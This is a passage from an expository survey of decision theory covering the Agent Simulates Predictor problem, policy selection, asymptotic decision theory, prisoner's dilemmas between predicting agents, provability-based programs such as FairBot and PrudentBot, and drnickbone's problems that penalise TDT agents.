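The simplest fix is for the agent to decide quickly and leave most of her computing power unused. Vladimir Nesov tried to turn this into a rule in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012). He started from a well-known argument in the theory of computation that no program can predict what every other program will do. If such a program existed, an agent could run it on her own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted. Nesov calls doing the opposite of the prediction the diagonal step.

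An agent can use the diagonal step against its own reasoning, as the chicken rule does. Suppose there is a proof, of length at most L, that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and that a program might also find a misleading proof, within the same length limit, that one-boxing pays nothing. One-boxing can't pay both amounts, so the two proofs could be combined into a proof, only a little longer than 2L, that the program does not one-box. Nesov's program therefore begins by checking all proofs up to that length, and if it finds one that predicts its choice, it chooses otherwise. It would find the combined proof and one-box, which would make the proof's conclusion false. This can't happen if the axioms are sound, so the misleading proof can't exist. A commenter pointed out that lengthening the check changes the program, which may change L, so the method may not work for every design.

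For ASP, Nesov applies the same trick to the prediction. He assumes that the predictor tries to prove that the agent one-boxes and predicts two-boxing if it fails, so it never wrongly predicts one-boxing. The agent's rule is to two-box if she proves within her first M steps that the predictor predicts one-boxing. Two-boxing would then make the prediction wrong, so she cannot find such a proof in those steps. But she may still prove that *if* she one-boxes, the predictor will have predicted it. If she finds that proof early enough, she can act on it at once.

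Suppose the predictor can run for a million steps and the agent for a trillion. The agent's rule covers her first 1,000 steps, and in those steps she proves that the predictor will expect one-boxing if she one-boxes. She stops there and takes only box B. The predictor has plenty of time to check her 1,000 steps, and she stops too early to simulate the predictor's million.

Wei Dai objected that an agent who goes through all proofs up to a certain length is bound to find the prediction, because a simulation of the predictor is itself a proof of what it does. Nesov answered that M is very small compared with what the agent could do, and that she decides before she reaches a proof that long. This meets the objection only if she finds the conditional proof in time, which Nesov did not show. The difficulty Slepnev described remains, because to prove that the predictor can follow her, the agent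 must know that she will stop early. Nesov listed as an open problem a formal proof that the agent one-boxes and that the predictor expects it.

Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to avoid predicting. Nesov suggested that she might avoid predicting every event that she could still predict by assuming a particular choice. He thought that this might be what it means to control an event. The condition would at least exclude the weather. If the agent can prove that it will rain if she one-boxes and that it will rain if she two-boxes, she can already prove that it will rain. The prediction in Newcomb's problem is different because it varies with her choice. Nesov offered his suggestion as an idea, not a complete decision procedure.

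### Choosing a policy after brief thought

An agent who decides early can't use what she might have learned by thinking longer. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes that she think briefly, choose a policy for using what she learns later, and then keep thinking.

His agent is based on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a betting market where simple programs trade on whether statements are true, with prices set so that no program can make unlimited money without risking much. After a short run, it might give a 10% chance that a distant digit of pi is zero, and with more time that probability would move close to 0% or 100%, depending on the digit.

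In ASP, the agent's brief thought has to be much shorter than the predictor's calculation, which is shorter than the agent's full calculation.

1. After thinking briefly, the agent compares policies. She doesn't yet know the prediction, but she can see that it will depend on which policy she picks.
2. The predictor has enough time to reproduce this stage of her thinking, so it can learn her policy and respond to it.
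3. The agent goes on thinking and may work out the prediction. She then does whatever her policy requires.

If the agent's policy were to work out the prediction and then do whatever pays more, the predictor would leave box B empty, so she takes only box B. How often she should one-box depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks she is at least 95% likely to one-box, she does best to one-box with a probability just above 95%, which pays about $1,000,050 on average. If it puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that she will one-box, she does best to one-box every time.

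This method extends Dai's idea, choosing before looking, to what the agent learns by calculation. Unlike Nesov's agent, she can still benefit from her extra computing power when her policy calls for it. But the method depends heavily on the length of the first stage. She may choose a silly policy if the stage ends while the market's prices are still chaotic, and if it runs too long, she will have already worked out the prediction. Demski has no rule for finding the right length and calls the method "just a dirty trick". His results describe long-run behavior over a sequence of problems with increasing computing time, so they don't guarantee that a particular agent will choose well on a given problem.

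In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo asked why the agent could not first spend an even shorter time deciding how long the first stage should be. That might help if choosing the length is easier than choosing the policy, but somebody would still have to set the length of the new first stage.

The length of the first stage also affects other problems. Suppose Omega offers the counterfactual mugging but uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Under policy selection, the agent pays if the digit is too hard to calculate in the first stage. With a shorter first stage, she would pay on easier digits too. Demski regards this as a real trade-off because, to cover more such cases, the agent must take seriously possibilities that a little more thought would show to be absurd. In his reply to Ngo, he also warned that an agent could miss chances to cooperate if she ignores too little of what she could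 work out, but that ignoring too much might hand control to beings that we would say do not exist.

Demski doubts that any length of first stage would solve the Troll Bridge problem. An agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll blows it up if she crosses as one of the random experiments she uses to learn. She can apparently prove, by a roundabout argument based on Löb's theorem, that crossing is a bad idea even when she isn't experimenting. As her computing time grows, even a very brief first stage eventually becomes long enough for her to find that argument, and from then on she refuses to cross. Policy selection also doesn't let her reconsider the policy after thinking for longer, unless the policy already allows it.

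### Learning which world rewards one-boxing

Asymptotic decision theory also builds on logical inductors but takes a different approach. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), by the LessWrong contributor Diffractor, compares it with a more ordinary learner in a repeated version of ASP. The ordinary learner usually does what has paid best so far and occasionally experiments with something else. The predictor is too weak to foresee when the experiments will happen, so they don't affect what is in the box. The learner therefore always finds that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. It two-boxes more and more often, the predictor notices the trend, and the learner ends up with $1,000 a round.

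An agent that follows asymptotic decision theory starts with a list of models of the world, called embedders. An embedder takes a whole strategy, such as "always one-box", and returns the payoff that someone with that strategy would receive. In each round, the agent does the following.

1. It puts its own strategy into each embedder and discards any whose answer doesn't match the payoff it really gets. Diffractor calls this step the reality filter.
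2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates how much it could earn with the best available strategy.
3. It picks the embedder that promises the most and follows the best strategy for it.

The correct embedder for ASP puts the agent's strategy in both the predictor's forecast and the agent's own action. It gives $1,000,000 for "always one-box" and $1,000 for "always two-box". Suppose the agent has been two-boxing and also has an embedder in which box B is always empty. Both embedders fit its experience so far, but the correct one has a higher maximum payoff, so the agent tries one-boxing. Once the predictor expects one-boxing, the agent gets $1,000,000, and the reality filter discards the other embedder.

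This is close to TDT's rule of changing the agent's output wherever its computation runs, but here the agent can also test its diagram against what happens. This partly answers the complaint that somebody has to supply the right diagram, although somebody still has to supply the list. Diffractor is about 90% confident that the theory also succeeds in Parfit's hitchhiker. It doesn't pay in the counterfactual mugging, so on these problems it gives the same answers as TDT in its natural form.

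The list of embedders has to be finite, because the agent always believes the most promising model it hasn't yet ruled out. Suppose pressing a button always gives the agent an electric shock. In one model, the button gives one shock and then a reward on every later press. In another, it gives two shocks and then rewards, and so on without end. However many shocks the agent has had, some remaining model still predicts that the next press will bring a reward, so the agent keeps pressing. The theory also treats each choice separately and does not handle plans with several steps.

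Nobody has proved that the theory works well in general. The original paper included a theorem that its method for picking a strategy does at least as well as any strategy on its list, but Diffractor shows that the theorem is false. In one counterexample, the agent and an opponent who uses the same method succeed only if they make the same move. "Always choose the first move" and "always choose the second" both succeed every time. The paper's method mixes equally good strategies half and half, so both players pick at random and match only half the time. Diffractor states a more limited conjecture for the theory as a whole, but suspects that it is false too.

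Infra-Bayesianism, a later line of work, starts from the fact that an agent's model of the world cannot contain a complete model of the agent herself. She uses sets of probability distributions instead of assuming that one of her hypotheses is exactly right. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it "basically solves all the paradoxes", and gave Newcomb's problem and the counterfactual mugging as examples. Neither problem requires the agent to have more computing power than the predictor, so solving both would not necessarily solve ASP.

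### Whether the problem is fair

Perhaps a decision theory should not have to solve ASP. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* (2018), Chris Leong argues that it is not a fair problem in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. How the agent reasons affects her payoff, because the predictor can predict her reliably only if her algorithm is simple enough.

Suppose that two agents would both take only box B and leave the $1,000 behind. The first reaches this decision through a short argument that the predictor can follow. The second simulates the predictor and thinks for a trillion steps before deciding. In Slepnev's model, the predictor might find a proof that the first agent one-boxes but fail to find one for the second, because it can't follow the second agent's reasoning. The first agent would then get $1,000,000 and the second would get nothing, even though both made the same choice.

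ASP is still quite different from a problem in which a being pays people only if they pick an option for its place in the alphabet. An agent who cares only about money could find and follow the short argument for one-boxing, but she would have to set aside her usual reasons for choosing to win the alphabetical prize. One commenter on Leong's question saw no point in defining a class of fair problems that excludes ASP, since ASP doesn't look impossible to solve. He thought it captures something about real-world bargaining, where a weaker party can benefit from a stronger one's ability to predict it. Leong replied that life is often unfair, and that people who become too good at a game sometimes give the other players a reason to remove them.

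Leong also suspected that any theory that does well in ASP must do badly elsewhere. The commenter answered that an agent could first identify the kind of problem she faces and then apply whichever theory suits it. This combination would be a decision theory that does well both in ASP and elsewhere. But the agent would have to identify ASP before she had worked out the prediction, and policy selection has the same timing problem.

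Another contributor to the discussion had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, using single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. ASP fits none of them, and he had found no suitable definition for programs without oracles. His classes may be a better guide to where UDT works than to whether ASP is fair.

The best argument that ASP is fair uses a long series of rounds. The agent and the predictor both know what happened in all the earlier rounds, and the predictor is a logical inductor. If the agent keeps taking only box B, the predictor will learn to expect it, whatever her code looks like. Her payoff then depends on her policy, not on how she carries it out.

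This seems to change the problem, since someone who meets the predictor only once has no earlier rounds to build a record. It also suggests that an agent who cares only about the present round might prefer to two-box out of impatience rather than by mistake. Defenders of one-boxing reply that a logical inductor can learn from similar cases that it calculates for itself before any real round. If both sides have time to think first, the predictor is likely to be right even in the first round, and an agent disposed to one-box gets more money in that round too. However, the predictor needs the agent's source code to do this, so an agent whose code is too complicated for the predictor may still find the box empty.

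## Two agents each predict the other

In Newcomb's problem, only the agent has money at stake. If the predictor also has something to gain, and the agent tries to predict its behaviour, each is both an agent and a predictor. The simplest game of this kind is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They can't communicate and will never meet again, and each cares only about her own winnings.

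| Her payoff | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $3 | $0 |
| She defects | $5 | $1 |

A CDT agent treats the other player's choice as fixed. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is greater for every p. Two CDT agents therefore defect and get $1 each, though both would have preferred the $3 each from mutual cooperation. Soares and Fallenstein report that many decision theorists think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy of oneself.

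Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is Newcomb's problem in another form. Suppose each of two players may take or leave $1,000, and gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other player leaves theirs. Each player's choice then serves as the prediction in the other's game. Taking the $1,000 leaves a player $1,000 richer whatever the other player does, but if both take it, each gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

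### Players who run the same computation

Suppose both players follow TDT, and each knows that the other runs the same computation. The diagram has one logical node with an arrow to each player's act. If a player sets the output to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $3. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1. So she cooperates, even though she doesn't care what the other player wins, and the other player does the same. The $5 and $0 outcomes cannot occur because they would require one computation to return two different results.

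She could also randomise. If both players independently cooperate with probability x, each gets 1 + 3x − x² dollars on average. This rises with x and reaches $3 at x = 1, so with these payoffs she does best to cooperate every time.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT gives good advice to someone who can tamper with one of the players. If the players are copies and a programmer can change only one of them before the game, she should make it defect, because the other will still cooperate. If she is writing the code that both copies will run, she should make it cooperate. A TDT agent deciding what to do is in the second situation, because its copy will reach the same conclusion.

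Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of superrationality, an idea from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. A superrational player assumes that a problem has one right answer and that equally rational players will find it. She then asks which answer would be best if everyone gave it. In 1983, Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all nineteen others at the payoffs above. Fourteen defected and won $43 each, while the six who cooperated won $15 each. Each would have won $57 if all had cooperated, or $19 if all had defected.

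One reader of Yudkowsky's early posts objected that if players may reason from symmetry, nobody needs TDT to solve the prisoner's dilemma. The objection has some force, because in a perfectly symmetrical game both approaches give the same answer for nearly the same reason. But two identical causal agents defect even though they could prove that their choices will match, because CDT does not take that fact into account. TDT has a rule that does, and the rule still applies without symmetry. For example, a TDT agent defects against someone who will cooperate whatever happens, and takes the $5.

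### Players who are only partly alike

Hofstadter's friends were not copies of one another, and a player usually can't be sure how closely another person's reasoning follows hers. Suppose that with probability q, the other player's choice matches hers because it depends on the same computation, and that otherwise he decides independently and cooperates with probability r.

Cooperate: 3q + 3r(1 − q)

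Defect: q + (1 + 4r)(1 − q)

Subtracting the second from the first shows that cooperation is better when 2q is greater than (1 − q)(1 + r). The left side is her expected gain from cooperating with a linked player, where she gets $3 instead of $1. The right side is her expected loss from cooperating with an independent one, where she gives up $1 if he defects and $2 if he cooperates.

| Chance that an independent player cooperates (r) | Value of q above which she cooperates |
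|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 3/7, or about 43% |
| 1 | 1/2 |

The threshold rises with r, so she has more reason to defect if she expects independent players to cooperate more often. About 30% of Hofstadter's friends cooperated. If the independent players among them had cooperated at that rate, a TDT agent in the group would have done better by cooperating only if at least eight of the other nineteen were running her computation.

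These thresholds are much higher than in Newcomb's problem, where a q of 0.001 was enough, because the prize for cooperating is no longer a thousand times the cost. They are still well below certainty. Soares and Fallenstein mention an AI program in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know how it works and can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. If they match its choice 90% of the time, the program averages $2.70 by cooperating and $1.40 by defecting at the payoffs used here.

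Partial likeness can also reward a minority that defects. Suppose that 80% of a population runs one computation and 20% runs another, and that players meet at random. If the minority defects, a member of the majority gets $2.40 on average by cooperating and would get $1 by defecting, so the majority cooperates. A member of the minority then gets $4.20 on average by defecting and would get $3 by cooperating. In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky suggested that belonging to a small correlated group might let an agent get away with defecting, but he doubted that anyone could exploit this deliberately. If an agent has a reason to leave a large group, the other members have the same reason, so they all leave together. And if every small group decides it can defect because it is small, the small groups together make up a large group of defectors.

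### Dividing ten dollars

Unequal players raise a different difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev's 2011 LessWrong post formalising ASP. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate him completely. He doesn't know exactly how UDT works, but he has heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and settle for 1, so he writes 9. The agent works out that he has written 9 and proves that writing 1 pays $1 and any other number pays nothing, so it writes 1. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the agent is the better predictor.

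LessWrong contributors have called this the "stupid winner paradox", and it resembles ASP in that the agent loses by working out what the other party will do. One contributor saw no paradox, arguing that if the weaker player writes 9 whatever happens, he is equivalent to a rock with "9" painted on it, and nobody can get more than $1 against a rock. This argument doesn't fit the human in the story, because he writes 9 only because he expects the agent to give way, and would write something else if he expected it to hold out.

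Another reader suggested that a sensible agent would refuse to be the sort that writes 1 when it predicts that the other will write 9. Someone replied that everyone wants a theory that reasons this way, and that the hard part is writing one down. The proof-based version of UDT can't do it, because by the time it chooses, it has already proved that the other agent writes 9.

The agent could adopt a policy of writing 5 whatever it predicts. If the human understands this, he writes 5 and they get $5 each. If he writes 9 anyway, the agent gets nothing. The policy beats giving way whenever the chance that he understands is above 20%. But he can reason in the same way about a policy of always writing 9. If both do this, both get nothing. Two copies of one TDT agent avoid this, since they must write the same number and 5 is the best one. When the players differ, applying TDT requires knowing which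 player's policy is a response to the other's.

### Which player moves first

Neither player in the ten-dollar game moves first in time, but the human gets the advantage that usually goes to the first mover, because the agent's choice depends on his and he never has to respond to the agent's. This advantage comes from the order of logical dependence, which can be the reverse of the order in time.

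Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has the source code of an AI agent that trades shares, and can predict perfectly what it will do. She can release a virus that will crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million within a day. She is cautious and releases the virus only if she is sure that the agent will pay. A CDT agent pays, since by then the virus is out and $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the threat. A TDT agent refuses, by the same reasoning that leads it to pay Parfit's driver, because the researcher's decision depends on the agent's even though she acts first.

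This works because the researcher looks at the agent's policy and responds to it. Suppose instead that some blackmailers release the virus without making any prediction. If an agent who refuses to pay still faces an attack with probability d, refusing costs $150 million × d on average, while always paying costs $100 million every time. Refusing is then better only if d is below two-thirds. A blackmailer would therefore want a reputation for ignoring the victim's policy, just as the victim would want one for ignoring threats.

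Yudkowsky admitted in 2009 that he couldn't say in general who goes first. His version of TDT at the time applied only when the other party's behaviour was a function of the agent's choice alone. That function is specified in Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, and it follows from symmetry in the prisoner's dilemma between two TDT agents. But a player may want her choice to depend on *how* the other player's choice depends on hers. For example, she may want to cooperate only with someone who cooperates if and only if he predicts that she will, and to defect against someone who cooperates unconditionally. If the other player has the same preference about her, each player's choice depends on a condition about the other's conditions, and so on without end.

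The regress causes trouble even with simple strategies. A copier does whatever she predicts the other player will do, and a contrarian does the opposite. Two copiers can both cooperate or both defect, and either outcome makes both predictions correct, so their strategies don't determine which will happen. A copier and a contrarian have no consistent outcome, because the contrarian does the opposite of whatever the copier predicts, as in Nesov's diagonal step, so at least one of them must be unable to predict the other.

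A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* used this gap to build a case in which TDT loses. Omega has two TDT programs, and a person submits a third program, whose code the other two can read. Omega then matches programs at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. The players don't know which program they are playing against.

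- If the person submits a CDT program, each TDT program has a 50% chance of facing its twin. Cooperating is worth 2.5 on average and defecting is worth 1, so both cooperate. The CDT program defects and gets 6.
- If the person submits a TDT program, everyone cooperates and it gets 5.

So the person should submit CDT, even if she follows TDT herself. The commenter added that a TDT agent who had to play in person would rewrite herself to defect, though Yudkowsky meant TDT to make such rewriting unnecessary.

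Yudkowsky answered that the example fell outside the class of problems he had claimed to solve, because the TDT programs respond to how the third program decides and not just to what it does. That is true, but the restriction is considerable, since most dealings between agents who can read each other have this feature. He also asked what would happen if the two TDT programs committed to defecting whenever somebody submitted CDT. The CDT program would then get 1, and the person would do better to submit TDT. Carrying out the threat would lower each TDT program's payoff by 1.5, so the outcome depends on whether the person chooses in response to the programs' policy or the programs choose their policy in response to hers. Yudkowsky called this an open problem and compared it to throwing one's steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. Later writers on LessWrong call it the commitment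 races problem.

### Programs that prove things about each other

Some of the regress has since turned out to be harmless, at least for computer programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two such programs are in equilibrium, because if one player switches to a different program, the other player's program will defect. But the two programs will also defect if their code differs by a single space.

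Patrick LaVictoire, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and three others published a more robust solution in 2014, which Soares and Fallenstein cite as limited progress towards recognising the same algorithm in another form. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although one might expect that nothing would settle whether they cooperate or defect, since each copies the other. They cooperate because of a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. By this theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

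1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate, and S is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out step 2, because it only involves reading the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves S.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Neither program runs the other, so there is no endless nesting. The two can have different text and even be in different programming languages, since the proof concerns what they do. If the axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Proof search also avoids a contradiction when a copier is paired with a contrarian, because a program that finds no proof has made no prediction. If the contrarian defects when it proves that FairBot will cooperate, and otherwise cooperates, neither program finds the proof it is looking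 for, so FairBot defects and the contrarian cooperates.

FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, even though it would gain more by defecting. PrudentBot, from the same work, cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This test needs slightly stronger axioms. FairBot defects against such a program only because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists without assuming its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators to get the $5. It is close to the player Yudkowsky described in 2009, who wants to cooperate only with those whose cooperation depends on hers.

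These results assume that each program has the other's complete code and can search proofs of any length, which would require a halting oracle. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches limited to proofs of a certain length, so two programs can still cooperate if that limit is large enough.

Reading each other's code lets two programs agree on a fair split of ten dollars, but it doesn't settle who should get the larger share or make a fair split any likelier than an unfair one. Suppose one program writes 9 and the other writes 1, but each writes 10 if the other's code differs from a specified text. Anyone who replaces either program gets nothing, so the arrangement is stable. A similar pair that writes 5 and 5 is just as stable. Tennenholtz proved more generally that any outcome can be an equilibrium between some pair of programs if it gives each player at least as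 much as she could secure against an opponent trying to harm her.

### Players who simulate each other

Simulation is easier to carry out than a search for proofs, but it brings back the regress of simulations within simulations. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld avoided this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move.

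When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations stops as soon as one of them cooperates outright, and each program above it copies that choice, so both always cooperate. With ε at 5%, the chain is 20 levels long on average. A program that always defects against one of these programs gets $5 in 5% of games and $1 in the rest, an average of $1.20, when it could have had $3 by cooperating. With these payoffs, always cooperating is the best reply if ε is at most a third. The method assumes that the opponent finishes its calculation and can't tell a simulated game from the real one.

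The original method doesn't work in general for three or more players. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have since extended it. They proved that if the programs can all see the same random numbers, simulation supports as wide a range of equilibria as Tennenholtz's comparison of texts. Without shared random numbers, it supports fewer equilibria.

Vojtěch Kovařík, with Oesterheld and Conitzer, studied another arrangement, in which the players watch a simulation of their own game together before they choose. The simulated players have usually watched a simulation too, and so on, with some chance at each level that no further simulation runs. This is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly. Suppose that each game has a probability c of being a simulation for players one level up, and that everyone defects after seeing a defection. A player who has seen only cooperation is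 the real one with probability 1 − c, in which case defecting pays $5. If she is simulated, the players above her will see her defect and the real game will end in mutual defection, which pays $1. Defecting is therefore worth 5(1 − c) + c on average, which is less than the $3 from cooperating whenever c is above one-half. Even a causal agent would then cooperate, for the same reason that Aaronson would take one box, provided she cares about the real player's winnings. Everyone always defecting is still an equilibrium too.

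### Agents who predict themselves

All these programs start with a full description of their opponent. An agent in the world has to learn about other agents by observing them, while they learn about her. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary agents. Alexei stands outside his environment and treats it as a function, choosing whichever input gives the best result. Emmy is part of her environment, so her choice is one of the facts she is reasoning about, and she must be smaller than the environment. If it also contains someone modelling Emmy, a complete model of the environment would have to include that person's model of her.

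Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an agent should predict her own actions with the same model she uses for everything else. Standard learning agents treat their own choices as free inputs, as Alexei does, so they can't learn anything about another player from what they choose. An agent who is uncertain about her own future behaviour can treat another player as possibly running a similar algorithm, which makes her decision evidence about what he will do. She can learn something like the q of the earlier calculation from experience, whereas the TDT agent had to be told it. Such agents can cooperate in games where standard agents can't, and idealised versions of them can form consistent predictions of each other without an endless regress. The idealised agents begin with every computable hypothesis about the world, weighted by simplicity, so no real computer could run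 one. They also treat their acts as evidence, as followers of EDT do. In the prisoner's dilemma this leads to the same choice as TDT, but in other problems it would not always do so.

Agents that learn by trial and error may move in the other direction. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from China, on prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and receives rewards. Over 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as before to judge CDT the correct theory. When it favoured a rival theory, it mostly chose FDT or UDT and seldom EDT. The shift extended beyond the model's play to its answers to abstract questions about decision theory.

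## The predictor has simulated a TDT agent who may not be you

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills box B according to what it expects the player to do. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (drnickbone, 2012) describes two games in which the predictor instead goes by what a TDT agent does, whoever the real player is. TDT agents earn less in these games than followers of any other theory. This is awkward for TDT's defenders, who usually recommend it by pointing to how much its followers earn.

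In the first game, Omega, which always tells the truth, presents the usual two boxes. It says that before the player came in, it simulated this same game with a player who runs TDT. If the simulated player took only box B, Omega put $1,000,000 in the real box B. If she took both boxes, Omega left the real box B empty. Omega does not reveal her choice.

A TDT player runs the same computation as the simulated player and can't tell which of the two she is. She takes only box B, because setting her output to "only B" gets the real player $1,000,000, while setting it to "both" gets the real player $1,000.

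A CDT player can follow this reasoning too. She concludes that the simulated player took only box B and that her own box B is therefore full, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An EDT player does the same, because once she has worked out that the box is full, her choice gives her no further evidence about what it contains.

The TDT player gets only $1,000 less than the other players, but Omega can widen the gap by putting more money in box A. If box A holds $900,000, a TDT player still takes only box B, since $1,000,000 is better than $900,000, while everyone else takes both boxes and leaves with $1,900,000.

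Omega needs only one simulation, because it never pays the simulated player and so doesn't have to work out what her boxes contain. Some readers suspected an infinite regress, because if Omega truthfully makes the same announcement to the simulated player, it must already have run a simulation for her, and another before that. To keep the announcement true, one reader suggested that Omega tell each player that either it has already simulated the game or she is in the simulation.

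It matters that the simulated player faces exactly this game. If Omega had simulated a TDT player in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the simulated player would have heard a different announcement than the real one, so by Yudkowsky's definition the two would be running different computations. A real TDT player could then infer that the simulated one had taken only box B, and take both boxes like everyone else. In drnickbone's game, both TDT players hear the same announcement and have no other information to base their choice on.

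### Ten boxes

In the second game, Omega presents ten boxes numbered 1 to 10, and the player may take only one. Nine are empty and one holds $1,000,000. Omega has simulated a TDT player in this game many times and put the money in the box she was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, it chose the lowest-numbered one.

A TDT player wins only if she picks the box that her own computation is least likely to pick. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than 10%. She does best to pick each box with probability 10%. All ten boxes then tie, so the money goes into box 1, and she wins $100,000 on average. Anyone else can follow this argument, take box 1, and win $1,000,000 every time. With a hundred boxes, the TDT player would win one game in a hundred, while anyone else could still win every time.

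The TDT player can also follow the argument, but she can't use it. If her computation returned "box 1", the simulated players would all take box 1, the other nine boxes would tie at zero, and the money would be in box 2.

It is normal to need to be unpredictable. Someone who owns a safe, for example, should choose the combination at random if thieves are good at guessing how people choose. If Omega broke ties at random, no player of any kind could do better than 10%. TDT's disadvantage comes from the tie-breaking rule, which lets outsiders who know that TDT players favour no box work out where the money is. Outsiders could lose this advantage if TDT players became very slightly less likely to pick one of the boxes. The TDT players' own chance of winning would hardly change, but the money would move to that box, and an outsider would have to reproduce their probabilities exactly to find it.

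### What makes a problem fair

It is easy to invent a being that punishes the followers of a particular theory. In a game that drnickbone calls Discrimination, Omega leaves box B empty if it detects that the player runs TDT, and otherwise puts in $1,000,000. The player's choice doesn't affect what is in box B, so everyone takes both boxes, including the TDT player, who gets $1,000 while the others get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky had described much the same predictor in his 2010 paper, and he saw no reason to judge a theory by how such a being treats the theory's followers. He needed a rule that would exclude this kind of case but not Newcomb's problem.

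His rule concerns what determines each player's payoff. He calls a problem decision-determined if the only fact about a player that affects her payoff is the sort of choice she makes in a decision she really faces. Her genes, name and way of reasoning can matter only through that choice. In Newcomb's problem, the sort of choice she makes affects her payoff twice, when the predictor fills box B and when she takes her boxes.

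Yudkowsky also defines a narrower class of action-determined problems, in which the mechanism responds only to acts the player has already performed. No agent can systematically do better than a causal decision theorist in these problems. Newcomb's problem is outside this class because the predictor responds to the player's choice before she makes it.

A record of past results can't settle whether a problem is decision-determined. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines, A and B, and two genotypes.

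| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| First genotype | Ill for a week | Ill for a month |
| Second genotype | Ill for a week | Ill for a day |

Suppose everyone who has taken vaccine B happened to have the first genotype. The records would show a week of illness after A and a month after B, as if only the choice mattered. But someone who knew she had the second genotype would be foolish to take A.

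A causal decision theorist might say that only action-determined problems are fair. On this view, paying people for what they are going to choose is as arbitrary as paying them for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol and he wants $100 in return. The driver doesn't care how his passenger reasons. He might as well be choosing between two kinds of box, one of which produces $100 when taken to town. This is a good answer to the claim that such payments are arbitrary, since people constantly treat one another according to what they expect. But Yudkowsky concedes that the hitchhiker's problem isn't purely decision-determined, because some people blush more easily than others whatever they are going to do.

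By Yudkowsky's definition, drnickbone's games are fair. Omega runs the same TDT program whoever is in the room and never examines the real player.

| Game | Omega fills box B if | Decision-determined? | TDT player gets | CDT player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The player does not run TDT | No | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | It expects the player to take only B | Yes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
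| drnickbone's first game | A simulated TDT player takes only B | Yes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The first of drnickbone's games even seems to be action-determined. The TDT program takes only box B, so the box is full for every player, and taking both always pays $1,000 more. Gloria, Yudkowsky's imaginary agent who knows what each sort of decision pays, would take both boxes. Yudkowsky wanted TDT to agree with Gloria on every decision-determined problem that the agent fully understands. In this game it can't, unless we say that the TDT player doesn't fully understand her situation. That is somewhat plausible, because she can't know what the simulated player does until she knows what she will do herself.

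Several readers thought the games were unfair in a way that Yudkowsky's definition had missed, because every player except the TDT player knows that she is not the simulation. The TDT player lacks this information because of the theory she runs, and no decision she makes could give it to her. That is true, but the definition covers only what players are paid, not what they know. In the discussion, drnickbone asked for a better definition under which these games would be unfair.

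A causal decision theorist could make a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, where she faces an empty box because of the theory she follows. The usual reply is that a different choice would have got her the million. In drnickbone's game, however, no output of the TDT player's computation would pay her more than $1,000,000. One could therefore separate the cases by asking whether an agent has done as well as she could, rather than as well as anyone could.

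### When Omega may simulate either theory

A version with a coin toss treats CDT and TDT alike. Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT player if it lands heads or a TDT player if it lands tails. Omega then fills box B if the simulated player takes only that box. The real player knows these rules but not how the coin landed.

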